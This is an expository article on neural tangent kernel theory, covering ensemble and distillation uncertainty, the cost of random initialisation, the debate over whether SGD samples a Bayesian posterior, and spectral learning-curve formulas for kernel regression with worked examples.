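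In the ReLU example, the extra function raises the variance across networks from 0.648 to 1.556. He et al. proved that, in general, the NTK-GP posterior is at least as uncertain as a standard deep ensemble, which is at least as uncertain as the NNGP posterior.

The first test of the method used 20 noisy points from x sin(x), in two clusters with a gap between them, and networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Only the modified ensemble reproduced the calculated NTK-GP variance. Standard ensembles were overconfident away from the data.

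They trained on the first 700,000 flights in a date-ordered dataset of flight delays and tested on later ones. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones when the test flights came soon after the training flights, and better when conditions had changed more. They then trained on MNIST digits and tested on a mixture of MNIST and NotMNIST, a set of images of letters, counting every prediction on a letter as wrong. The modified ensembles of ten networks made about 0.2% more errors on the digits. On the mixture, their error was over 15% lower among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, there was no clear difference.

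This fits the theory, since a method that always reports more uncertainty should do better when overconfidence is the problem and worse otherwise. He and colleagues write that one can't say in general when the extra variance will help, because in practice the model is always misspecified. For classification, they also had to tune the scale of the labels relative to the kernel, and found that this scale could trade accuracy on familiar data against caution on unfamiliar data. An architecture's NTK therefore does not determine how uncertain the network should be.

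### Removing the random start

Someone who needs only the posterior mean does not have to train an ensemble. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues subtract the starting function and add whatever prior mean m(x) the user wants:

f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀) + m(x).

They call this a shifted network. The subtraction doesn't change the gradient with respect to θ, so the tangent kernel is the same, but the output starts at m(x). In the infinite-width limit, training ends at the posterior mean with prior mean m, whatever the random initial weights were. The method must store the initial weights, which doubles the memory, and run the initial network forward once for each prediction.

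Setting the last layer's weights to zero also makes the output start at zero, but it changes the kernel. The output's gradients with respect to the earlier layers' weights are proportional to the last layer's weights, so they start at zero too, and in a wide network they stay negligible. Training then gives the posterior mean for the NNGP kernel instead of the NTK.

Choosing a suitable prior mean can also reduce the number of training examples needed. In a synthetic test, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained a network on one sum of sine waves, then used it as the prior mean for learning a second sum with the same slowest component. Test error was lower than with a zero prior mean at every sample size, and the improvement was greatest with 20 or fewer examples.

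Theorists often avoid the random start another way, by building the network so that its parts cancel at the start. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) uses hidden units with paired output weights of +1 and −1, and gives a computer-checked proof that the training error of a wide two-layer tanh network decays exponentially from this start. Such results describe a network that reaches the posterior mean, but the networks people usually train start from a random function.

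### Uncertainty from a single pair of networks

Random network distillation measures how unfamiliar an input is without training an ensemble. It trains a network u to copy the outputs of a fixed network g, which has random weights, at the training inputs. The remaining error at a new input measures that input's novelty. The method had worked well in practice, but it was unclear what kind of uncertainty the error represented.

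Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, answered this for infinitely wide networks. Training is linear in this limit, so the error u − g after training is what remains of the starting error, u_0 − g. The two networks are independent and both have covariance C, so the starting error has covariance 2C. The expected squared error is therefore exactly twice the variance of a deep ensemble, or 1.296 in the ReLU example. The task's labels do not affect it, because the variance across initialisations does not depend on them.

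The two networks usually have several outputs each. In the infinite-width limit, these outputs behave as independent functions even though they share hidden layers. With K outputs, half the average squared error has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks.

Because this method reproduces the ensemble's variance, it has the same mismatch with the Bayesian posterior. Zanger and colleagues correct this mismatch by replacing g with the random function h that He and colleagues used, which is built from the slopes of u before training. The starting error u_0 − h then has covariance k, and the error after training is a sample from the NTK-GP posterior minus the posterior mean. Adding this error to a separate estimate of the posterior mean, which a shifted network could supply, gives a full posterior sample.

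Zanger and colleagues tested both equivalences on two-layer networks, with 10 training points and 5,000 test points in three dimensions. The gap between the distillation errors and the ensemble variances fell sharply as the width increased. This small test confirms the limit more than it shows how the method performs on real tasks. The outputs' independence also relies on the hidden layers not learning features. Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens at finite width, where the hidden layers do learn features.

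### What a random start costs in accuracy

The part of the random initial function f_0 that remains after training also adds error. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show that starting from f_0 and learning a target f* gives the same test error as starting from zero and learning f* − f_0. A random start therefore makes the task harder by adding a random function to the target.

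The added difficulty depends on how rough f_0 is. Let c_i be a function's component in the kernel's i-th eigenmode, and define the function's smoothness as the largest s for which the sum of c_i²/λ_i^s is finite. Any function with a finite norm has a smoothness of at least 1. Chen and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, f_0 has a smoothness of only 3/(d + 1), where d is the number of input coordinates. The difference f* − f_0 is then no smoother than this, however smooth the target f* is.

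The squared error therefore falls only about as fast as n^(−3/(d + 3)), even with the best stopping time. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, they also proved that no stopping time that grows with n gives a faster rate. With d = 10, the rate is n^(−0.23), compared with n^(−0.69) for a network that starts at zero and learns a target of smoothness 2. Halving the error takes about 20 times as many examples from the random start and 2.7 times as many from zero.

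In experiments with 5 and 10 input coordinates, the error fell faster with n when the network's initial output was zero. Chen and colleagues made it zero with a mirrored start, in which they trained the difference between two networks that began with identical weights.

They also argue that the result counts against NTK theory as an account of practical networks. They estimated the smoothness of the labelling functions under the NTK as 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.09 for CIFAR-10. The corresponding values of 3/(d + 1) are about 0.004, 0.004 and 0.001. If the theory held, ordinary random initialisation should ruin performance on images, which it evidently doesn't.

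This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the theorem assumes that the inputs fill all d dimensions, while natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. If the images varied in only 15 effective dimensions, for instance, the starting function's smoothness would be roughly 3/16 = 0.19, above the estimate for CIFAR-10. We also can't infer much from a slow rate about how large the leftover is at a given sample size. The experiments are good evidence that a zero start helps wide networks on smooth, low-dimensional targets, but the case against the theory on images requires measuring the leftover there directly.

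### Testing the tangent kernel's uncertainty

Even an exact NTK-GP posterior is only as trustworthy as its prior. Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026), in *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, tested this on the particle-physics problem of reconstructing a function that describes how the proton's momentum is shared between two types of quark. They chose a known function as the truth, generated 248 artificial measurements with realistic, correlated noise, and checked whether each method's stated uncertainty was consistent with its actual error.

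For the tangent-kernel method, they took a finite network at some stage of training and used its output as the prior mean and its empirical NTK as the covariance. They then conditioned this GP on the data, including the noise. Their main measure was normalised bias, the error at the measurement points in units of the predicted uncertainty, allowing for correlations, which should be about 1. It was 9.505 with the network at initialisation, so the stated uncertainty was too small by nearly a factor of ten. After 5,000 epochs of training it was 0.674, so the stated uncertainty was slightly too large. GPs with standard kernels scored between 0.625 and 1.154.

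A second test used the reconstructions to predict measurements from the HERA collider, some of them outside the range of the training data. On one of the two HERA datasets, the kernel at initialisation worsened the fit by about five standard deviations, while the other methods changed it by less than one.

The central prediction from initialisation was also poor and missed the function's peak, so the value of 9.505 reflects a large error as well as a small predicted uncertainty. The test used one network and one set of simulated noise, and the measure covered only 4 independent directions in the data at initialisation and 19 after training. The network was also finite, and the prior mean still included its starting function. The test therefore does not refute the infinite-width theory, but it shows that the posterior from a randomly initialised network can combine a large error with a small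 predicted uncertainty on a realistic problem, even when the noise model is correct.

The improvement after training suggests that the kernel had adapted to the task. *AdaptNTK* (2026), a method for estimating uncertainty in neural models of atomic interactions, also uses the trained network's kernel. Using this kernel is not strictly Bayesian inference, because the labels influence the prior and are then used again as data. Using the data twice tends to make a posterior overconfident, although in the proton test it was slightly underconfident.

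## Whether training draws networks from a Bayesian posterior

A fully trained, very wide network computes the mean of a Gaussian-process posterior plus a term that depends on its random initialisation. People often confuse this result with the separate claim that stochastic gradient descent approximately samples from a Bayesian posterior. The prior here is the distribution of untrained networks, and one can sample from the posterior by repeatedly drawing a network's parameters at random and keeping the network only if it fits every training label. According to the claim, stochastic gradient descent, started many times from random parameters, reaches each function about as often as this procedure does. If so, the distribution of untrained networks explains why trained ones generalise, and the optimiser is mainly a fast way to find one that fits.

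### Frequencies and means

The sampling claim is about how often each function occurs in classification, where a function is a list of predicted labels. The posterior mean is a single real-valued function, so it has no frequencies to compare.

The earlier ReLU network has one hidden layer, one training input with label +1, and a test input at a cosine of 0.5 to it. At the test input, a sample from the NNGP posterior is positive 78% of the time, a very wide trained network 72%, and a sample from the NTK-GP posterior 65%. All three distributions have a positive mean, so a classifier that used the mean would always predict +1. The gap between 72% and 78% shows that the sampling claim can only be approximate.

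*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei, 2017) makes an older claim that sounds similar, but it concerns a single run with a constant learning rate. Such a run moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and with the right settings the weights it visits approximate a posterior. This result describes the weights near one optimum, not which functions separate runs end at.

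### The 2021 experiments

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the sampling claim on small image and text tasks. They turned each dataset into a two-class problem, such as odd against even digits for MNIST. They fixed a training set and a test set, usually of 10,000 and 100 images, and considered only networks that classify every training image correctly. They defined a function as the string of labels that such a network gives to the test images. Two networks that give the same labels count as the same function, even if they differ on other images. With 100 test images, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

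To estimate how often training reaches each function, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each from a new random initialisation, stopped each one at the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, and counted how many had learned each function.

Random sampling is much harder to measure. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) notes that a random function fits n two-class labels with probability 1/2ⁿ, and that random networks can do even worse on small training sets because they tend to give every input the same label. With 10,000 labels, sampling random networks until one fits would take far too long. Mingard and colleagues therefore used the NNGP posterior. For squared loss, they treated the labels as +1 and −1 with a noise variance of 0.002, drew samples from the exact posterior and kept only their signs. The posterior for cross-entropy has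 no exact formula, so they used expectation propagation, which approximates the posterior by a Gaussian, to estimate the probability of each function that training had found.

The main comparison used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on MNIST with squared loss. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both training and the Bayesian posterior, and each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. This is a strong bias towards accurate functions, since only about one in 10²⁵ possible labellings makes three or fewer errors.

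The table gives results for squared loss. A shared function is one that appeared among both the trained networks and the GP samples.

| Task | Trained networks' probability on shared functions | GP's probability on shared functions | Average test error, networks and GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 97.7% | 99.96% | 1.88% and 1.61% |
| Radar signals from the ionosphere, fully connected network | 99.8% | 43.1% | 4.59% and 5.41% |
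| IMDb film reviews, LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence) | 77.0% | 54.1% | 5.22% and 5.04% |
| MNIST with 20% of training labels randomised | 24.3% | 99.3% | 13.4% and 5.80% |

The overlaps depend on the number of samples, and the film-review result comes from only 2,200 trained networks. Convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, also showed a strong correlation. But in one of those tests, both methods returned the same function over 99% of the time, so few samples of other functions were left to compare.

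The MNIST agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so multiplying 100 per-image probabilities gives a good estimate of the probability of any common function. The two methods therefore agree on roughly 100 error probabilities, most of them close to zero, which in practice means they agree on which few images are hard.

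Mingard and colleagues also drew functions from the infinite-width limit of gradient descent, which the NTK governs. These functions had a similar average error, 1.69%, but covered only 65.8% of the trained networks' probability. The NTK therefore matched training less well than the NNGP kernel did, although the theory of wide networks would lead one to expect the opposite. They suspected that the limit's infinitesimal learning rate was the cause. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) adds that a match with the NNGP requires the weights in every layer but the last to stay close to their starting values, as Mingard expects in wide networks. Networks that train only the last layer are indeed exact NNGP samples, but small changes to many weights can add up. With 784 inputs and 1,024 units per layer, the hidden layers of this network contribute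 about as much to its tangent kernel as the last layer does, so it is still unclear why the NNGP matched training better.

### What the optimiser changes

The posterior does not depend on the optimiser, so any difference between optimisers comes from the optimisers themselves. With cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, the average MNIST error was 2.63% for Adagrad, 2.20% for Adam, 1.23% for Adadelta and 1.02% for RMSprop, all variants of stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, the error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512, and quadrupling the learning rate at 512 lowered it to 2.14%. Under squared loss, larger batches generalised better instead.

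Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order, which is accurate on a scale of 10³⁰, but a factor of 2.6 in test error is large for someone choosing an optimiser. They offer the posterior as an explanation of why networks with so many parameters generalise at all, and treat how to tune a network that already generalises as a separate question. The posterior can also reflect a change of architecture. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the best function found on Fashion-MNIST under both methods.

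Their explanation for the agreement is heuristic. The posterior probability of a function is proportional to its volume, which is the share of parameter space that produces it, weighted by the starting distribution. The set of starting points from which training reaches a function is its basin of attraction. Volume and basin size are different quantities, but if volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, functions with larger volumes should usually have larger basins.

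This argument holds only if the differences in volume outweigh everything else that affects training. Randomising a fifth of the MNIST labels spread the posterior over many more functions, and the match broke down, as the last row of the table shows. The match was also weak with only 1,000 training examples, where the functions found by GP sampling covered about 40% of the Adagrad networks' probability. The evidence for the sampling claim is therefore strongest on easy tasks with clean labels and plenty of data.

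### Where the approximation breaks down

Mingard's thesis later tried a convolutional network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Overall accuracy was similar, at 83.9% for the GP and 85.3% for the trained networks. (The thesis labels these figures as errors, but on a two-class task they only make sense as accuracies.) But the two methods differed on individual images. The GP misclassified two of them about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained networks. Mingard takes this as a sign that the networks learned features that the prior lacks, and concludes that the prior alone is not enough to understand generalisation. The second conclusion is safer than the first, because even without feature learning, a wide trained network has the mean of the NTK-GP rather than that of the NNGP, which could explain some of the differences.

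The other experiment used five-layer tanh networks on MNIST with unusually large starting weights. Under such a prior, the posterior has a large variance at each test image. For example, if its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 4, a sample has the wrong sign 40% of the time even though the mean has the right sign. With the largest starting weights, individual GP samples had an average error of 41.0%, while the GP's mean would have had an error of about 10%. Networks trained with Adam had an error of 9.81%. Mingard writes that Adam here "acts like kernel ridge regression, rather than sampling from the posterior".

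In this case the two Bayesian claims make different predictions, and the posterior mean is much closer to the observed result. Their predictions were nearly the same on the original MNIST task, because a single function with one error had about half the probability, so a typical sample and the mean agreed on almost every image. The kernel limit does not explain the tanh result either. Under squared loss, a very wide network would keep part of its large random initial function and would also make frequent errors. Mingard suggests that training reduces this variance by updating the directions with large eigenvalues faster than the rest.

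### From the posterior to a simplicity prior

Many readers took a broader lesson from the 2021 paper, that neural networks generalise because they have a built-in preference for simple functions. Joar Skalse, one of its authors, brought the work to AI-alignment researchers in a post called *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. The argument has four premises:

1. Training reaches functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability.
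2. Among functions that fit the training labels, posterior probability is proportional to prior probability.
3. The prior favours simple functions over complex ones by a huge factor.
4. The functions that people want networks to learn are simple in the same sense.

The second premise is Bayes' rule when the labels have no noise. A function that fits has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is its prior probability and P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit.

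For the third, a perceptron with two binary inputs a and b shows the bias on a small scale. It outputs 1 when xa + yb + z is positive, where x, y and z are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In a comment on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a LessWrong post that explains this research, drocta calculated the probabilities of some of the resulting functions. The function that always outputs 1 has probability 13/48, "or" has 2/48 and "and" has 1/48. If all 16 functions were equally likely, each would have 3/48. By symmetry, the function that always outputs 0 also has 13/48, so the two constant functions take up more than half of the parameter space.

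Mingard and co-workers had earlier proved a general result of this kind. For a randomly drawn perceptron with no constant term, every possible number of 1s in the output table is equally likely. So with seven binary inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/128, compared with 1/2¹²⁸ if every function were equally likely. Mingard calls this bias fairly trivial, since it doesn't explain why some functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s are more common than others.

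The more general argument comes from algorithmic information theory. Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The bound is approximately

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f, and a computable measure stands in for K in practice. The idea is to give probable functions short code words. A function with probability 1/2²⁰ gets a code word of about 20 bits, and a program that contains the code word and a description of the network can reconstruct the function. The function can't need a program much longer than that. (The proof assumes a finite set of parameter settings, so for real-valued weights it is more of a guide than a theorem.)

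The fourth premise is that real problems have simple answers, because a preference for simplicity helps only when they do. Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that MNIST images vary in about 15 effective dimensions, although each has 784 pixels. This makes it more plausible that a simple rule can label the images correctly, but doesn't prove it.

### Large volume, simple function

In a comment on the same LessWrong post, a user called interstice objected to the third premise. The bound shows that functions with large volumes are simple, but not that simple functions have large volumes. It only sets an upper limit on P(f), and a simple function can be far below that limit. A network that made every function equally likely would also satisfy the bound.

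The function "a and b differ" is about as easy to describe as "and", but no setting of the perceptron's x, y and z produces it, so its volume is zero. Larger networks also fail to learn some simple rules. Copying a binary number from input to output is a very simple rule, but a plain fully connected network trained only on odd numbers doesn't reliably copy even ones.

Mingard replied that the papers claim only the direction that the bound supports. Mingard also cited Skalse's discussion of the copying function as a known case of a simple function with a small volume, and said that theory suggests such cases are rare. If training finds functions in proportion to their volume, Mingard added, the copying function's small volume would explain why networks struggle to learn it.

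I think this reply defends the papers but not the broader lesson. For a network to generalise, the function it needs to learn must have a large volume compared with the other functions that fit, and the bound leaves this direction open. Mingard and colleagues provide direct evidence for it on MNIST. They estimated the posterior for labellings with different numbers of errors and found that it falls roughly exponentially as errors increase. That measurement supports the third and fourth premises together for MNIST, but a new task would need its own measurement.

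Another commenter objected to the term "Kolmogorov complexity" for simplicity, because the measures in the experiments capture only some ways of compressing a function, and Mingard agreed that it is not the best measure here. The experiments on MNIST used the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images that have another input close by with a different label, which is nearer to smoothness than to program length. Since the posterior came from a GP, its bias must also come from the NNGP kernel, which gives the most prior variance to modes with large eigenvalues. So in these experiments the simplicity prior may be little more than the spectral bias of a kernel. The prior also depends on the initialisation. Deep tanh networks lose their bias towards simple functions when the initial weights are large.

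### Whether a Gaussian process can stand in for random networks

The 2021 experiments compared trained networks with a GP, which only approximates randomly sampled networks. Mingard and colleagues chose wide networks to make this approximation a good one. For cross-entropy, the second approximation, expectation propagation, tended to give probabilities that were too low, so they rescaled them. The factor was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, but 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. Rescaling leaves the correlations intact, but the absolute agreement in the rescaled cases is partly due to it.

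They did test actual random sampling on a problem small enough to allow it. A network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units had to learn a function from 32 of its 128 possible inputs. They drew the network's parameters at random ten billion times and kept every draw that fit those 32 inputs. The frequency with which each function appeared correlated with how often training found it, and the two frequencies had a similar order of magnitude. Training with cross-entropy loss made the most likely function about twice as probable as it was under random sampling. Expectation propagation did badly on the more complex target functions and, for the most complex, never found the same function twice.

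Chiang and co-workers later compared gradient descent with random sampling, under the name "Guess & Check". *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that the two generalised similarly, at least on the very simple tasks tested. Nobody can do this at scale, because the chance of drawing a trained network at random is too small. The same paper compares it to the chance of guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. Such a tiny volume rules out a direct check, but it is not evidence against the sampling claim, which is about the relative sizes of volumes.

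### Tasks that need learned features

interstice's other objection was that the agreement may not extend to harder tasks. In the infinite-width limit, conditioning on the data changes the distribution of the weights in the last layer only, so a randomly sampled network has the same hidden features as an untrained one. Networks trained by gradient descent do learn features, and in some infinite-width limits they still do. A trained network might develop a unit that detects cars, for example, where a GP would have to combine a huge number of random features. interstice expected the car detector to generalise better but acknowledged that this was conjecture.

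Mingard replied that learned features make a network more compact without improving its inductive bias. Mingard argued that sampling only the last layer, on top of random, frozen hidden layers, gives the same posterior as sampling the whole network. From this Mingard concluded that wide networks don't need learned features, and that narrow ones need them only because a few random features can't express the right function.

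In a finite network, whether random sampling selects useful features depends on whether we redraw the hidden layers after a failed draw. Suppose two hidden layers are equally likely, and a random last layer fits the data one time in ten with the first and one time in a thousand with the second. If we sample whole networks and keep those that fit, we get the first hidden layer 99% of the time. If we instead draw one hidden layer and redraw only the last layer until the network fits, we get each hidden layer half the time. Random sampling can therefore select useful features in a finite network, an effect that a GP leaves out. This doesn't show whether gradient descent selects the same features, and Mingard wrote that finding out would take a rigorous comparison of finite networks trained by random sampling and by gradient descent.

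Mingard's thesis has since reported evidence that learning features improves generalisation as well as making networks more compact. A five-layer convolutional network with frozen random features needed about 1,000 units in its final hidden layer to fit the MNIST training set, and it then reached 95% accuracy on test images. With all its layers trained, the network reached nearly 100% on both the training and test sets with as few as 20 units. The random features were therefore sufficient to fit the training data but generalised less well, although a still wider frozen network might have closed some of the gap.

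## Predicting the test error of kernel regression

For kernel regression, we can calculate how well a kernel's preference for some functions over others suits a given task. A short formula uses the kernel's eigenvalues and the target function's component in each eigenmode to predict the average test error for any number of training examples and any ridge parameter. The formula also applies to very wide networks that start with zero output, with the NTK as the kernel.

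*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derived the formula and applied it to wide networks. The paper built on an estimate for Gaussian processes that Peter Sollich had published about two decades earlier. Several groups have since derived the formula in other ways. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest version.

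### Learnability

Predictions on new inputs depend on the kernel's eigenmodes over the whole input distribution. These are functions φ_i(x) for which the average of k(x, x')φ_i(x') over random inputs x' equals λ_i φ_i(x). From here on λ_i is this eigenvalue. Earlier it mostly meant an eigenvalue of the n-by-n matrix K, whose large eigenvalues are roughly n times as big. The modes are orthonormal, so the average of φ_i(x)φ_j(x) is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The target is f*(x) = Σ_i v_i φ_i(x), where v_i is its component in mode i, and each label is f*(x) plus noise of variance σ².

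Suppose we train on noiseless labels from a single mode, φ_i. The learned function's component along φ_i is 1 if regression has learned the mode perfectly and 0 if it has learned nothing. Simon and colleagues call this component the mode's learnability, and L_i is its average over training sets.

The learnabilities of all the modes add up to at most n. Training on the labels φ_i(X) gives the function k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹φ_i(X), whose component along φ_i is

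λ_i φ_i(X)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹φ_i(X).

The sum of λ_i φ_i(X)φ_i(X)ᵀ over all modes is K, so the learnabilities add up to the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹. Each of the n eigenvalues of this matrix is the fraction of one pattern in the labels that ridge regression fits. No fraction exceeds 1, so the total is at most n. When δ = 0 and K is invertible, every fraction is 1 and the total is exactly n.

This sum rule holds for every kernel and every training set, so no kernel is good at everything. With n examples, the learnabilities of the modes total n, and the choice of kernel determines only how that total is divided among them. Simon and colleagues checked this on a circle of ten points, using each of the ten modes in turn as the target. The learnabilities summed to n for kernel regression and to approximately n for wide trained networks.

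The rule also shows that kernel regression needs a very large number of examples to learn some functions. One example is the parity function on strings of d bits, with d odd, which is +1 if the number of 1s is even and −1 if it is odd. For the kernel of any fully connected network, this function has the smallest learnability in a group of 2^(d−1) modes, so its learnability is at most n/2^(d−1) and its test error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, the error is at least 0.82, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

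### The error formula

The sum rule does not tell us how the modes share the n units. The theory's main approximation is that

L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ),

with the same number κ for every mode. The value of κ follows from

Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ = n,

where δ/κ is the part of the budget that the ridge penalty uses up. Modes with eigenvalues far above κ are almost fully learned, and modes far below it are hardly learned at all. More examples lower κ.

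Multiplying the equation by κ shows where this threshold comes from:

nκ = δ + Σ_i κλ_i/(λ_i + κ).

Without the sum, κ would be δ/n. The sum adds to the explicit penalty δ, and a mode with an eigenvalue far below the threshold adds almost exactly that eigenvalue. Modes that the data cannot determine therefore act as an extra ridge penalty on the others, so κ can be positive even when δ = 0.

The expected test error, including the noise in the test labels, is

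E = [n/(n − Σ_i L_i²)] × [Σ_i (1 − L_i)²v_i² + σ²].

The second bracket contains two sources of error. Averaged over training sets, the learned function has the component L_i v_i in mode i, so it misses (1 − L_i)v_i. The test labels also contain unpredictable noise with variance σ².

The first bracket, which I will call the overfitting factor, accounts for chance variation between training sets. Regression attributes some of the noise and some of the unlearned part of the target to the wrong modes. In the theory, the learned component in mode i has variance L_i²E/n across training sets, as if every training label contained an error of variance E. Adding these variances to the second bracket gives E = [second bracket] + E·Σ_i L_i²/n, and solving for E produces the overfitting factor.

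The formula predicts different test errors for true and random labels, which the classical bounds could not do. Zhang and colleagues' two training runs used the same images, so for a kernel method both would have the same eigenvalues, κ and learnabilities, and only the components v_i would differ. Random labels have no structure for the strong modes to capture, so they behave as pure noise.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, showed the same effect on two real tasks. They used a two-layer network's NTK to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and, separately, 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but the 0-versus-1 labels had more of their squared size in the top modes, and the test error on that task fell faster with n. The formula closely predicted both error curves.

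### A worked example

Suppose the kernel has 10 strong modes with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak modes with eigenvalue 0.001. With n = 100 and δ = 0, the equation for κ is

10/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.001 + κ) = 100,

which gives κ ≈ 0.0101. Each strong mode has a learnability of 0.99 and each weak mode 0.09. The strong modes use 9.9 of the 100 units, and the weak modes share the other 90.1. The sum of squared learnabilities is 17.9, so the overfitting factor is 100/82.1 = 1.22.

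For a noiseless target of unit size that lies entirely in the strong modes, the predicted test error is 1.22 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0001. If the target lies entirely in the weak modes instead, the predicted error is 1.22 × 0.91² ≈ 1.01, slightly worse than always predicting zero. Both fits match all 100 training labels exactly.

The table gives the results for other sample sizes. The strong target has label noise of variance 0.1, so 0.1 is the lowest error any method could reach. The weak target has no noise.

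| n | Strong learnability | Weak learnability | Overfitting factor | Error, noisy strong target | Error, noiseless weak target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.0007 | 1.57 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.003 | 2.17 | 0.33 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 900 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 9.19 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite | infinite | 0 |
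| 2,020 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0 |

(Above 1,010 examples there are more labels than modes, so K is no longer invertible. The last row describes ordinary least squares, with κ = 0.)

### When exact fitting does little harm

At n = 100, the function fits every noisy label exactly, yet its error is only 0.022 above the minimum of 0.1. This is possible because of the weak modes. Their part of the kernel, Σ_i 0.001·φ_i(x)φ_i(x') summed over the weak modes, is about 1 when the two inputs are the same and, if the modes behave like independent random variables, only about 0.03 in size when they differ. On the training set it therefore adds roughly the identity matrix to K, as a ridge of δ = 1 would. The strong modes fit the labels smoothly, as in ridge regression, and the weak modes fit the residuals by adding a narrow spike at each training input, where new inputs rarely fall.

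The spikes are harmless only if there are many more weak modes than examples. Suppose we replace the 1,000 weak modes with 100 of eigenvalue 0.01, which leaves the sum of the eigenvalues unchanged. With 100 examples, each weak mode then has a learnability of 0.90, and the overfitting factor rises to 11.1. The noisy strong target's error rises from 0.12 to 1.11, although the kernel still fits every label exactly and learns the strong modes just as well. In general, fitting noise does serious harm when Σ_i L_i² is close to n, which happens when about n modes account for nearly all of the total learnability.

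Many kernels are between these extremes. If the eigenvalues fall off as i^(−b), with b > 1, the overfitting factor for large n and δ = 0 is about b. With b = 2, exact fitting makes the error on noisy labels approach 2σ² as n grows, which is twice the unavoidable error. A ridge penalty that grows suitably with n removes this excess.

This explains some of what Belkin and colleagues saw in 2018, when kernels that fitted noisy labels still predicted well. It also shows why the learned function's norm was a poor guide to test error. The spikes greatly increase the norm but barely change the function's values at new inputs.

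### Double descent

In the table, the error on the noisy strong target falls to 0.12, rises without limit as n approaches 1,010, and falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent, though the term usually refers to error as a function of model size. The name dates from 2019, but *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) traces observations of the pattern back to 1991.

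Canatar and colleagues solved the simplest case, a kernel with N equal eigenvalues and no ridge. Writing α = n/N, the error measured against the noiseless target is

(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) when n < N, and σ²/(α − 1) when n > N.

The part of the test error due to the target falls steadily to zero, and only the noise produces the peak. Near n = N, only one function fits all the labels, and it has to use every mode at full strength to fit the noise. With fewer examples, many functions fit, and regression gives the one with the smallest norm. With more examples, regression can no longer fit every label, so the noise averages out.

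A ridge penalty prevents the peak. In the worked example with n = 1,010, setting δ = 1 lowers the overfitting factor from infinity to 1.18 and the error to 0.12. The weak modes' learnability falls to 0.38, but this does not add to the error here because the target has no component in them.

The noiseless weak target has a peak too, at about n = 11. Its labels contain no noise, but with so few examples the kernel cannot tell weak modes from strong ones, and it attributes most of the signal to the strong modes. The error therefore rises from the very first example. Simon and colleagues showed that this happens for any mode with

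λ_i < Σ_j λ_j²/(2(Σ_j λ_j + δ)),

a threshold of 0.45 in the example. They distinguish this effect from double descent, which needs a sharp drop in the eigenvalues, because it occurs with any set of eigenvalues if the target's own eigenvalue is small enough. A kernel that suits the task badly can thus do worse with a few examples than with none.

### What is proved

The sum rule is exact, but the common threshold κ and the error formula are approximations. Bordelon and colleagues derived them by adding one training example at a time. Each step requires the average of a ratio, which they approximated by averaging the numerator and denominator separately. They got the same answer from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Simon and colleagues instead treated the values φ_i(x) as independent Gaussian variables. The values can't be independent, since all the modes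 are functions of the same input. For instance, if one mode is x and another is proportional to x² − 1, the first determines the second.

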